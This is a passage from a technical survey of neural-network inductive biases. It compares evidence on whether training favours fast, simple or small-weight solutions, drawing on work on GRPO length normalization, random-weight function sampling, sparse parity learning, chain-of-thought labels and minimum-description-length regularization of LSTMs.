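Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001, so long wrong answers are discouraged less per token. Among correct answers, short ones are encouraged more per token.

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this division by length as a cause of longer answers, especially wrong ones, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). When they removed it and another normalization, their models used fewer tokens and reasoned about as well. So part of the growth in length under GRPO can come from the formula, even though nobody meant it to reward length.

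Without the division, each token gets the full advantage of its answer, and on average the update follows the gradient of the expected reward. If short and long answers are correct equally often, changing their length doesn't change that reward, so the objective doesn't push length in either direction. Similarly, Graves's formula doesn't favor either of two steps that have the same output when there is no ponder cost. A consistent drift toward shorter answers under these conditions would be a sign of a speed bias.

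Answers can also get shorter during reinforcement learning without a length penalty, but this isn't necessarily such a sign. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) traces both lengthening and shortening to PPO, an older algorithm. PPO often multiplies a token's credit by a factor λ for each token between it and the final reward. With λ at 0.95 and other terms left out, the total credit for a long answer is about 20 times the reward, whatever its length. The average per token is therefore about 0.2 times the reward for an answer of 100 tokens, but 0.02 times for one of 1,000.

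A longer answer dilutes the penalty when the reward is negative, and a shorter one concentrates the benefit when it is positive, so models tend to write more when they often fail and less when they often succeed. Fatemi and colleagues used this effect to shorten answers through a second round of training on a small set of problems, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The pressure toward shorter answers came from how the algorithm distributes credit, and it would have favored longer answers if the model had mostly been wrong. The result still looks like what a speed bias would produce, because the training didn't explicitly penalize length and accuracy didn't suffer.

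## How much of the bias is there before gradient descent begins?

In most of the experiments on halting and on chain of thought, the loss function or the training algorithm pushed running time up or down. Researchers can remove these influences by skipping training. They draw a network's weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times. If simple functions dominate the sample, at least part of the bias in trained networks doesn't come from gradient descent or weight decay.

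### Which functions random weights produce

This approach goes back to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting θ to the function the network computes with those parameters, and many settings give the same function. A distribution over weights therefore gives a distribution over functions, where P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f.

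They measured P(f) for a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. There are 128 strings of seven bits, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

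1 / (r · ln 2^128)

which gives the most common one about 1%. If this pattern holds for all functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't reveal probabilities far below one in ten billion and so cover only about eight of the 39. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv (LZ) compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files. It counts how many new patterns turn up as one reads through the string. All the common functions had low LZ complexity, as predicted by a bound that earlier work had derived for a wide class of maps:

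P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the compression-based estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, ten more bits of complexity reduce the upper bound on a function's probability by a factor of about a thousand.

The bound comes from giving common functions short codewords, much as common words are given short abbreviations. A function with a probability of one in a thousand can have a codeword of about ten bits. The codeword describes f completely when combined with a program that computes every function's probability and builds the code from these probabilities. The program is the same for every f. If the architecture is easy to describe, the program is short, so common functions have short descriptions.

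A function with a short description can still be rare if the network needs finely tuned weights to compute it. The bound also doesn't show that networks are biased, since a map from weights to functions that made all functions equally likely would satisfy it too. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove a bias, so the case for a strong one rests on experiments. They found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, though there they had to approximate the probabilities and used a different measure of complexity.

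### Turning the bias down

To test whether random networks' preference for simple functions helps explain why trained networks generalize, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of that preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They again used functions of seven bits, but their network had ten layers of 40 units and replaced ReLU with tanh, which squeezes each sum smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. When σ_w, the spread of the random weights, is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where small differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer. As σ_w increases, the network enters a chaotic regime, where the differences grow and simple functions become less dominant.

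Mingard and colleagues trained networks from starting weights with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 strings, and stopped as soon as a network got all 64 right. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those 64 examples. On simple target functions, the networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors on the remaining strings than those with σ_w = 1, and the functions they learned were typically more complex than the target. With σ_w = 1, the function learned most often was typically simpler than the target. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

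The networks with σ_w = 8 are still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. That isn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, every level of complexity has the same total probability, which is about what they found at σ_w = 1. If each extra bit instead divides the probability by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, the functions at one level of complexity are together about a million times as likely as those 100 bits simpler, even though each one is far less likely than any of the simpler ones.

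They then tried to predict what training would find, using this formula:

P(K | m examples) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the share of untrained networks that compute functions of complexity K. The error rate ε(K) measures how close functions of that complexity can come to the target. Mingard and colleagues averaged the second factor over the five closest functions. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The formula leaves out gradient descent, yet its predictions matched the main features of the distribution of complexities in 1,000 trained networks, for several targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w.

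σ_w also determines where gradient descent starts, so the extra errors at σ_w = 8 could have come from worse optimization alone. The agreement between prediction and training makes that less likely, because the prediction uses only untrained networks and the data. But the prediction covers only how complex the learned functions are, so trained networks could match it and still favor different functions of the same complexity. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger σ_w also led to more errors in tanh networks, but these tasks are too large for the same calculation.

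### Guessing weights until they fit

Another way to study the bias without gradient descent is to draw random weights repeatedly until a network fits the training data. If networks found this way generalize as well as trained ones, gradient descent adds little beyond speeding up the search. In 2021, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the functions that SGD finds with those that such sampling would find, and concluded that the two agree "to first order" for many data sets and architectures. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that this comparison relied on an approximation that holds for infinitely wide networks.

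Chiang and colleagues (2023) sampled finite networks directly, using a method called Guess and Check. Peleg and Hein describe it as drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and keeping only networks that classify every training example correctly. It works only with tiny training sets, because random labels for two classes match 16 examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 examples once in about four billion. Chiang and colleagues found that guessed and trained networks had similar test errors when their losses, adjusted for weight size, were similar. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalize and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

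Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, using 16 training images to distinguish handwritten zeros from sevens. They collected 2,000 networks with each method. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the study by Chiang and colleagues, its test accuracy averaged 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3%, while guessing did not improve.

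The large starting weights had hindered SGD because they produce large outputs. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is already close to zero and the gradient becomes too small to improve the network further. Large weights don't hinder guessing, because doubling all the weights in one layer of these ReLU networks doubles both class scores and doesn't change which is larger. The simplicity of guessed ReLU networks therefore can't come from a small weight norm.

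When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images, nearly all of them improved, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from an ordinary start. So SGD is biased towards some of the networks with no training errors over others. The guessed and trained networks both classify every training image correctly, but the trained networks have a lower cross-entropy loss. Peleg and Hein find that SGD leads to larger margins, meaning that an image has to change more before the network's answer changes, but the margin doesn't measure how much computation the answer takes.

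They also varied the size of the network, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. The tasks were telling pairs of digits apart and telling birds from ships in CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images.

| Change | Accuracy of guessed networks | Accuracy of trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | About the same | Higher |
| More layers | Lower | Lower or about the same |
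| Larger starting weights | The same | Much lower |

Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful when data is plentiful. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guessed networks too, but they compared networks of different widths at the same adjusted loss. When Peleg and Hein adjusted the loss by how sharply the output responds to changes in the input, the trend reversed. The averages in the table don't depend on either adjustment.

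The explanation for the effect of depth is less certain. Deeper random networks fitted the training images less often, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. But Peleg and Hein also mention that random networks can be biased toward giving every input the same label, and such a network can't fit two classes. Deeper networks might therefore fail because their functions are too simple, which would agree better with Huh and colleagues' finding that deeper random networks have lower rank.

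These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On the zeros and sevens, guessing beats a coin toss by 33 percentage points and SGD beats it by 46, so most of the improvement doesn't need gradient descent, but a substantial part does. Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why networks generalize at all, not how to improve them further. They also stopped training as soon as the network made no training errors, whereas Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, which gave SGD more time to move away from what random sampling would find.

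### The architecture sets the bias

Random networks don't always favour simple functions. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many architectures and evaluated each network on a grid of points. They measured the complexity of the output by its frequencies (how quickly it rises and falls across the grid), the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and its LZ compression. The three measures largely agreed.

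Untrained ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with more layers or larger weights. Residual connections and layer normalization lowered complexity, and multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised it. Width made no difference, which fits Peleg and Hein's results for guessed networks. Small weights are therefore associated with simple functions in some architectures even before training, but ReLU networks compute simple functions with large weights too.

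Teney and colleagues also built a network that adds up sine waves of all frequencies with random strengths, which gives functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it doesn't generalize. They say the results of Chiang and colleagues can't be reproduced with it, so random weights that fit the training data generalize only in an architecture where most weight settings give simple functions.

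The bias in untrained networks carries over to trained ones. In one task, a network had to decide whether the sum of several whole numbers falls in the first half of a repeating cycle. ReLU networks generalized when the cycle length was 10. With lengths of 7 and 4, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after being tuned toward higher complexity. Parity is an extreme case of this task, with a cycle length of 2. When Teney and colleagues took a network biased toward simple functions and started training from weights that computed a complex function, it still didn't end at a complex solution. So the bias doesn't seem to carry into training through the starting function.

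An untrained language model has a similar bias. Teney and colleagues drew random weights for GPT-2 a thousand times and generated 100 tokens each time. The sequences were fairly compressible, more so when ReLU replaced the model's usual activation function and less so when tanh or sine did.

In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 data sets. They repeatedly trained new networks and adjusted the function's shape to improve accuracy on held-out examples. For image classification, a search that began from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use, and accuracy hardly improved. When networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number on a scale, irregular activation functions did better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.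 On 16 tabular data sets, learned activation functions closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees. Researchers seem to have chosen components whose bias suits the tasks they worked on most, so part of the inductive bias of modern networks comes from human trial and error.

### Simple in which language?

These studies measure simplicity with a compressor, and the choice of compressor raises a problem. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg points out that any method of prediction favours simplicity in some language. His argument uses the correspondence between probabilities and codes that also underlies the bound on P(f). If each outcome with probability p gets a codeword of log2(1/p) bits, more probable outcomes get shorter codewords and so count as simpler. Even a network that preferred erratic functions would count as biased toward simplicity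 under a code that gave those functions the shortest descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues made a similar point about probability distributions in general.

Sterkenburg applies this to the study by Mingard and colleagues. He accepts that it is interesting, and possibly significant, if random networks follow a distribution like that of a popular compressor and this distribution suits real data. He rejects the suggestion that this distribution is a proxy for a universal preference for simplicity, such as the Solomonoff prior. Every method that a computer can run makes restrictive assumptions, and he thinks researchers should find out which data suit those of neural networks.

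Despite this objection, it is informative to say that many common networks favour functions that standard compressors can shorten, though it doesn't follow that they favour every function with a low K(f). Nobody designed LZ compression to match neural networks, so its agreement with P(f) could have failed. The preference for simple functions did fail in the network built from sine waves, and at σ_w = 8 it was too weak to help much. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that several other complexity measures correlate with P(f), though the measures differ in which regularities they detect.

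The same difficulty applies to claims about speed. Any function can be the fastest on some machine, because a machine could have that function built in as a single instruction. The claim that networks favour fast functions is therefore meaningful only if researchers choose the machine before they look at the results.

### Do fast functions take up more of the weight space?

The parameter-function map would favor speed if functions that are quick to compute had a higher P(f) than equally simple but slower ones. Measuring LZ complexity can't reveal this, because decompressing a string takes roughly one step per bit of output, so every function with a low LZ complexity has a program that is both short and fast. P(f) would fall as LZ complexity rises whether P(f) depended on K or on Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time.

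The two measures differ for functions with short but slow programs, which LZ compression doesn't detect. Suppose a short rule scrambles a list of 128 bits, and one function is the list after ten rounds and another is the list after ten billion. The two programs differ only in the number of rounds, so both are short, but one takes a billion times as long to run. A compressor that looks for repeated patterns finds few in either list, so it gives both about the same complexity as random lists. These studies didn't compare P(f) for such pairs.

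Valle Pérez and colleagues found that P(f) also correlates with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for f, a measure that comes closer to speed. But a repeated step has to be written out each time in an expression, so the correlation could come from a bias toward low total work or toward short descriptions, as with Hubinger's circuit priors.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In the argument for the bound on P(f), the decoding program first computes the probability of every function. This may take an astronomically long time, but the argument still holds because K ignores running time. The argument gives no such bound for Kt, and there seems to be no established argument that relates the volume of weight space a function occupies to Kt or to circuit size.

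The map also doesn't distinguish between algorithms, and a better measure of complexity wouldn't change that, because P(f) adds up all the weight settings that compute f, whatever algorithm they use. A network that computes parity with a tree of XOR gates and one that uses a chain count toward the same P(f), so even an exact value for every function wouldn't show which algorithm takes up more of the weight space. The earlier count of ways to lay out XOR gates in a twenty-layer network suggests that shallow circuits could have a large advantage, but it covered only exact layouts of two particular circuits. To check this by sampling, researchers would have to find random networks that compute the same function and sort them by algorithm. Random weights would almost never compute the parity of 64 bits, so the test would need a much smaller function that has both a fast and a slow algorithm.

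## Is the fast solution just the one that gradient descent finds first?

Random weights do badly even on a version of parity that gradient descent can learn. In sparse parity, the label is the parity of k of the n input bits, and the learner has to work out which k from examples. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the probability of a random network agreeing noticeably with such a function shrinks exponentially with n. Yet in their experiments, ordinary training learned the function when k was small. So ease of discovery differs from the share of weight space that a solution takes up. Changing k is the easiest way to see whether it also differs from speed, description length and weight norm.

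### Three or six hidden bits among fifty

| | 3 hidden bits | 6 hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| Description (naming the positions) | about 17 bits | about 34 bits |
| XOR gates | 2 | 5 |
| Serial depth | 2 levels | 3 levels |
| Squared weight norm, at 10 per gate | 20 | 50 |
| Possible sets of hidden bits | 19,600 | 15,890,700 |

With six hidden bits instead of three, the description is twice as long and the circuit has three more gates, but there are 811 times as many possible sets. The difficulty is finding the right set, not getting enough data to identify it. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 34 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is below one in a thousand, even for k = 6.

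These numbers alone don't separate ease of discovery from description length. Naming the positions in order wastes some bits. A code that ignores the order needs about 14 bits for three positions and 24 for six, and the number of possible sets is 2 to the power of that length. For a learner that tries one set after another, as in Levin's search, ease of discovery is therefore description length on another scale. Gradient descent can do better or worse than such a search, depending on how much information the gradient carries about the hidden bits.

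### Why the gradient is so faint

In parity, accuracy doesn't show whether a wrong guess about the hidden bits is close. A learner that has two of three hidden bits right gives the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a learner that has all three wrong.

Barak and colleagues show that the gradient can still contain a trace of the answer. If the bits and the label are written as +1 and −1, the label y is the product of the hidden bits. Consider a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1, trained with a loss that rewards agreement between its output and y. The size of the gradient for weight i is the average of

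y · x_i

over all inputs, with zero in place of this product whenever the unit is inactive. The unit is active when there are more +1s than −1s in the input. If bit i is hidden, multiplying by x_i cancels it out of y and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. Which sign is in the majority correlates more strongly with a product of fewer bits, so the hidden bits get larger gradients than the rest.

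With 51 input bits, four of them hidden, the gradient is about 0.0011 for a hidden bit and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one. With six hidden bits, these values fall to about 0.00007 and 0.000008. The number of examples needed to tell the two gradients apart is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between them, so finding six hidden bits from the first gradient takes about 270 times as many examples as finding four.

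Barak and colleagues tried 15 kinds of network and activation function on the parity of k hidden bits among n input bits, with n from 10 to 30 and k from two to four. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs at the best learning rate learned the parity within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the network, and faster than this for larger n.

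The error usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. During the flat stretch, the weights on the hidden bits were growing steadily, but this didn't affect the error until they exceeded all the other weights. If the networks had been searching at random, some of the million runs should have succeeded early, but none did. Larger networks should also have learned in proportionally less time if each unit were searching independently, but this didn't happen in networks with up to three million units.

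### Functions with stepping stones

A function can be easier to learn than a simpler one if it has parts that training can pick up one at a time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a quantity they call the leap. They write the target as a sum of products of bits and put the products in the order that keeps the steps between them as small as possible. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product then adds. They conjecture that for nearly all functions of a few hidden bits among d, an ordinary network needs about

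d^(leap − 1)

training steps, and never fewer than about d. The table applies this to three functions of four hidden bits among 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Target | Operations | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1z2z3z4 | 3 multiplications | 4 | about 1,000,000 |
| z1z2 + z1z2z3z4 | 3 multiplications, 1 addition | 2 | about 100 |
| z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4 | 3 multiplications, 3 additions | 1 | about 100 |

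The first function is the parity of four bits. The last, called a staircase, contains the same parity as its final term. The staircase takes more arithmetic to compute than the parity alone, and its description is up to five bits longer because the order of the hidden bits matters. Yet training should learn the staircase in about a ten-thousandth as many steps. At the start, the gradient for z1 is strong however many irrelevant bits there are. Once the network has a large weight on z1, the second term makes z2 easy to find, and so on. To learn the parity alone, the network has to find all four bits at once, and the correlation it can use to find them is only of order d^(−3/2), or about 0.001 here.

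So one function can be easier to discover than another even though it is slower to compute and more complex. The general formula is still a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks with bell-curve inputs and a modified training procedure. They also simulated ordinary SGD on a target with four terms, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 input bits respectively. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau in the error before each.

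These are different functions, so comparing them can't show which of two solutions to the same task training would produce. But the mechanism suggests that a slow algorithm could be easier to find than a fast one if each step of the slow one improves the predictions, while the fast one improves them only when it is complete.

### Does depth help only where shallow networks already do well?

In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) argue that gradient descent can train a deep network only if a shallow one could solve the task fairly well. Their main example is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n steps. The network has to tell points in the remaining pieces from points in the gaps.

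A deep network can do this efficiently by folding the line so that the pieces lie on top of one another and then treating them all as one. Ten units per layer and 2n + 1 layers are enough. A network with one hidden layer needs a number of units that grows exponentially with n.

How well a shallow network can approximate the solution depends on where the negative examples lie. If they are spread over gaps of all sizes, it can get many of them right by finding the few largest gaps. If they all lie in the smallest gaps, no shallow network of reasonable width does much better than chance. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that training a deep network almost certainly fails in this case too. A ReLU network's output is a line with a limited number of bends. At the start of training, the bends are very unlikely to fall inside any of the tiny intervals that matter, so the output is straight across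 each of them. The effects of the positive and negative examples on the gradient then cancel exactly, so the gradient is zero and the network doesn't learn.

The guarantee applies only to extremely fine patterns. For a network with five layers of 100 units and a 99% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 43 rounds of removal, which leaves pieces about 3 × 10^(−21) wide, too narrow for standard double-precision numbers to represent. The paper's experiments show a milder effect at a realistic scale. On a two-dimensional Cantor set with five rounds, the best networks of depth five made almost no errors when the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, but did much worse when most of them were in the finest gaps. On the Sierpinski triangle, another fractal, the position of the negative examples made no difference if the network was wide enough.

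Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that the same holds in general, so that gradient descent will fail to train a deep network whenever a shallow one can't do measurably better than chance. This could make trained networks look biased toward speed when they aren't. Training would fail on tasks that only a deep computation can solve, even approximately, so researchers who study successful networks would mostly see tasks with good shallow approximations. The conjecture is less informative about which solution a network learns when it could learn either a shallow or a deep one. In the experiments with evenly spread examples, deeper networks did better than shallow ones, so training didn't stop at the shallow approximation.

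The principle also has exceptions. Barak and colleagues trained networks whose units square their inputs. One hidden layer of these units can combine only two bits at a time, so it does no better than chance on the parity of four. With two hidden layers, the network can compute the parities of two pairs and then combine them. It learned to do this within 20,000 steps in all ten runs, with up to 30 input bits. With three hidden layers, networks learned six-bit parities within 50,000 steps, and some seven- and eight-bit parities within 500,000.

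The first layer could learn only because later layers were already in place. If it were trained alone, its gradient would be zero. This is a counterexample to the general principle, but not quite to the conjecture, which is about ReLU networks. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can learn the parity of four bits by itself. The parities were also small, whereas the conjecture is about cases where shallow networks are exponentially close to chance.

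### Supplying the intermediate steps

If a slow solution is missing only because gradient descent can't find it, making it easier to find should be enough for a network to learn it. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) did this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* by adding intermediate labels to the training data. The task was to compute the parity of half of the input bits, without being told which half. With 32 input bits, there are about 601 million ways to choose the 16 that count. The intermediate labels were the parities of eight pairs of these bits, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight. The model had to write these 14 labels in order before the final answer. During training, it received the correct earlier labels even when its own would have been wrong, a method called teacher forcing.

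A transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, easily learned the 32-bit task with these labels. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than two million steps. The solution it learned with the labels is slow, because it takes 15 outputs in sequence. Training without the labels did not find a faster solution that could, in principle, work in one pass. Attention can average the 16 hidden bits, and a layer of ReLU units can turn the average into their parity with the zigzag function described earlier.

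The labels help because they break one large search into several small ones. For example, there are about 537 million ways to choose eight hidden bits from 50. With intermediate labels, the model instead learns seven parities of two values each. The first involves one of 1,225 pairs of input bits. Later parities can also use earlier results, so the last has 1,540 possible pairs. The seven steps have only 9,660 possible pairs in total, because the possibilities add up instead of multiplying.

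*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves both sides of this contrast. Without intermediate labels, no training method that relies on slightly inaccurate gradients is guaranteed to learn a hidden parity of k bits in a polynomial number of steps when k is large, whatever the architecture. With the labels and teacher forcing, a one-layer transformer can learn it in a single update, and then takes k − 1 steps to compute an answer. The positive result relies on a fixed function in the network that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which two positions to average at each step. The negative result assumes gradient errors that are exponentially small but chosen to be as harmful as possible.

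Wies and colleagues proved a much more general result for a simple recurrent network. If the training data include a label for every gate of a circuit that computes the function, the network can learn, in a polynomial number of training steps, any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, so with 15 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, it is at most 1.5%. Length alone therefore doesn't make a computation hard to learn.

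*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) shows that a transformer can compute parity even without being trained on it. The paper starts with a one-layer transformer trained on "even pairs", an easier task that comes down to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. This comparison amounts to computing the parity of two bits. When the trained model is applied repeatedly, with each answer fed back in, it computes the parity of the whole string. The model had already learned the step that the slow algorithm repeats, and it only needed a procedure to run that step many times.

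These results show that the obstacle to learning the slow solution was finding it. They are weaker evidence about whether training would favor a faster one, because the loss scored the intermediate labels, so a model that skipped them would have fitted the data worse. A more direct test would remove the labels after the model has learned the task and score only the final answer, without restricting how many steps the model writes. If the model kept writing all the steps, that would fit the view that the slow solution had only been hard to find. If many models moved to fewer steps without becoming more accurate, and nothing in the training algorithm rewarded short answers, ease of discovery from the usual starting point couldn't be the whole explanation.

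If the model kept the slow solution, that would still be weak evidence against a speed bias. A model that gets every answer right may stay where it is because the gradient is close to zero.

### Do the first solutions last?

Several studies find that networks learn simple things first. According to *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), training starts with an essentially linear classifier, which then becomes more complex. The paper leaves open why this happens and which measure of complexity is the right one. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), by Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), by Belrose and colleagues, similarly claim that networks first use simple statistics of the data, such as the average brightness of each pixel, and only later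 use the ways in which many pixels vary together.

A linear classifier is both simple and shallow, so this order could make training look biased toward speed if it stopped early. But training usually improves on an early solution that still makes errors, because the loss can fall further. In the staircase example, the network keeps the first term it learns and builds on it. An early solution matters for inductive bias if it already fits the training data, because there is then less loss left to reduce. An early advantage can also sustain itself for a while, as happened with the collapsed exit gates of looped language models.

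The first solution to fit the data may not last. When Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 ReLU units on a small, fixed set of sparse-parity examples, it first memorized them and did badly on new inputs. Much later, it learned which bits determine the label and began to generalize, which is known as grokking. Stronger weight decay let networks learn the parity from fewer examples, but training failed when the decay was too strong.

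Training moved from the memorized solution, which was easier to find, to the parity solution. The parity solution is faster and shorter than a memorized list, so the switch alone would fit a preference for speed or for short descriptions. The effect of weight decay suggests that small weights were at least part of the cause.

It isn't clear how far such results apply to large models. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a general theory of training is emerging, but they expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. Sparse parity is both small and handcrafted. In larger networks, the solution that training finds first may be harder to identify, because the network can be at different stages of learning different parts of the task.

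## Can small weights be separated from a short description by experiment?

A parity rule has both smaller weights and a shorter description than the memorized list it replaces. To distinguish a preference for small weights from a preference for short descriptions, researchers need a task whose shortest exact solution has large weights, such as counting with an LSTM.

### Counting the bits

The minimum description length (MDL) objective is to find the solution H with the smallest value of

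|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the training data D given the network. The second term is the cross-entropy loss in bits, summed over the data, so a symbol to which the network gave probability q takes log2(1/q) bits. Memorizing the data reduces the second term but increases the first.

No algorithm can compute the shortest possible description, so in practice MDL needs a fixed code. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) writes each weight as a fraction. The code starts with one bit for the sign, followed by the numerator and the denominator in binary. Each of these two numbers has a prefix made up of a 1 for each of its binary digits and then a 0. The weight 2/5 becomes 1, 11010, 1110101, which is 13 bits.

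| Weight | Fraction | Bits | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 | 1 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 | 16,129 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 | 0.0005 |

Under this code, a simple weight is a round number, but not necessarily a small one. The L2 penalty for 127 is about 32 million times the penalty for 0.02234, but the code describes 127 in a third of the length.

### A perfect counter with enormous weights

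Lan and colleagues studied the language a^n b^n, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. It can't predict when the a's will stop, but the first b determines the rest of the string, so the network has to count the a's to predict the rest correctly.

An LSTM can keep the count in a memory value c, which it updates at every symbol:

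c ← f·c + i·g

The gate f sets how much of the old memory the network keeps, and the gate i sets how much of the new value g it adds. To count exactly, both gates must equal 1, and g must be +1 for an a and −1 for a b. But each gate is the output of the squeezing function σ, which gets close to 1 only for large inputs. With an input of 3, the gate is 0.953 and a stored count loses more than 60% of its value in 20 steps. With an input of 10, the count still loses about 7% over 1,500 steps.

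Lan and colleagues therefore built an LSTM by hand in which the 16 non-zero weights inside the memory cell are all ±127 or 254. This makes the leak negligible at any practical length. The squares of these weights add up to about 403,000, but the code describes the weights in only 310 bits.

For comparison, they trained 3,360 LSTMs of the same size, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the weight penalty and other safeguards against overfitting. The LSTM with the lowest loss on held-out strings had no weight penalty. Its training strings had at most 21 a's, and it made no errors on strings with up to 72. At 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. On strings with up to 1,500 a's, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right, while the hand-built network got all of them right.

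The table shows the lowest value of each training objective that Lan and colleagues found in the neighbourhood of the two networks.

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With an L1 penalty (coefficient 1) | 2,480 | 163 |
| With an L2 penalty (coefficient 1) | 372,000 | 420 |
| MDL, in bits | 3,920 | 5,880 |

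The two networks fit the training data equally well to three digits, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on whether small weights or short descriptions are preferred. The inaccurate network has smaller weights, while the exact one has a shorter description. Even an L2 penalty with a coefficient of one millionth would add 0.37 to the hand-built network's loss, which is more than its prediction loss.

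Training may have produced the inaccurate network for some reason other than its small weights. The winning run had no penalty. The exact counter has large weights, but it is also hard to reach, because LSTMs start with small weights and hardly any gradient gets through a gate that is close to 0 or 1.

Lan and colleagues picked two random directions in weight space and calculated each objective at 2,601 points on the plane around the hand-built network, without training from it. The MDL objective was lowest at the hand-built network. But a hand-built network that counted wrongly might also have been the lowest point, because almost any random step turns round weights such as 0 and 127 into long fractions, which take longer to describe. The L2 objective was lowest elsewhere, but the network at that point was 99.87% accurate. With L1, the accuracy at the lowest point was 100%, 96% or 0%, depending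 on the coefficient.

### Starting at the right answer

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) ran a stability test, which starts training at a known solution to see whether training keeps it. If training moves away from the solution, the reason can't be that the solution was hard to find.

The experiments used six languages: a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n, balanced brackets of one kind (Dyck-1) and of two kinds (Dyck-2), nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, there was a small recurrent network that gives every next symbol its true probability. These networks have no fixed layers. Any unit can feed any other, and each has its own activation function, so |H| also includes the bits for the units and connections.

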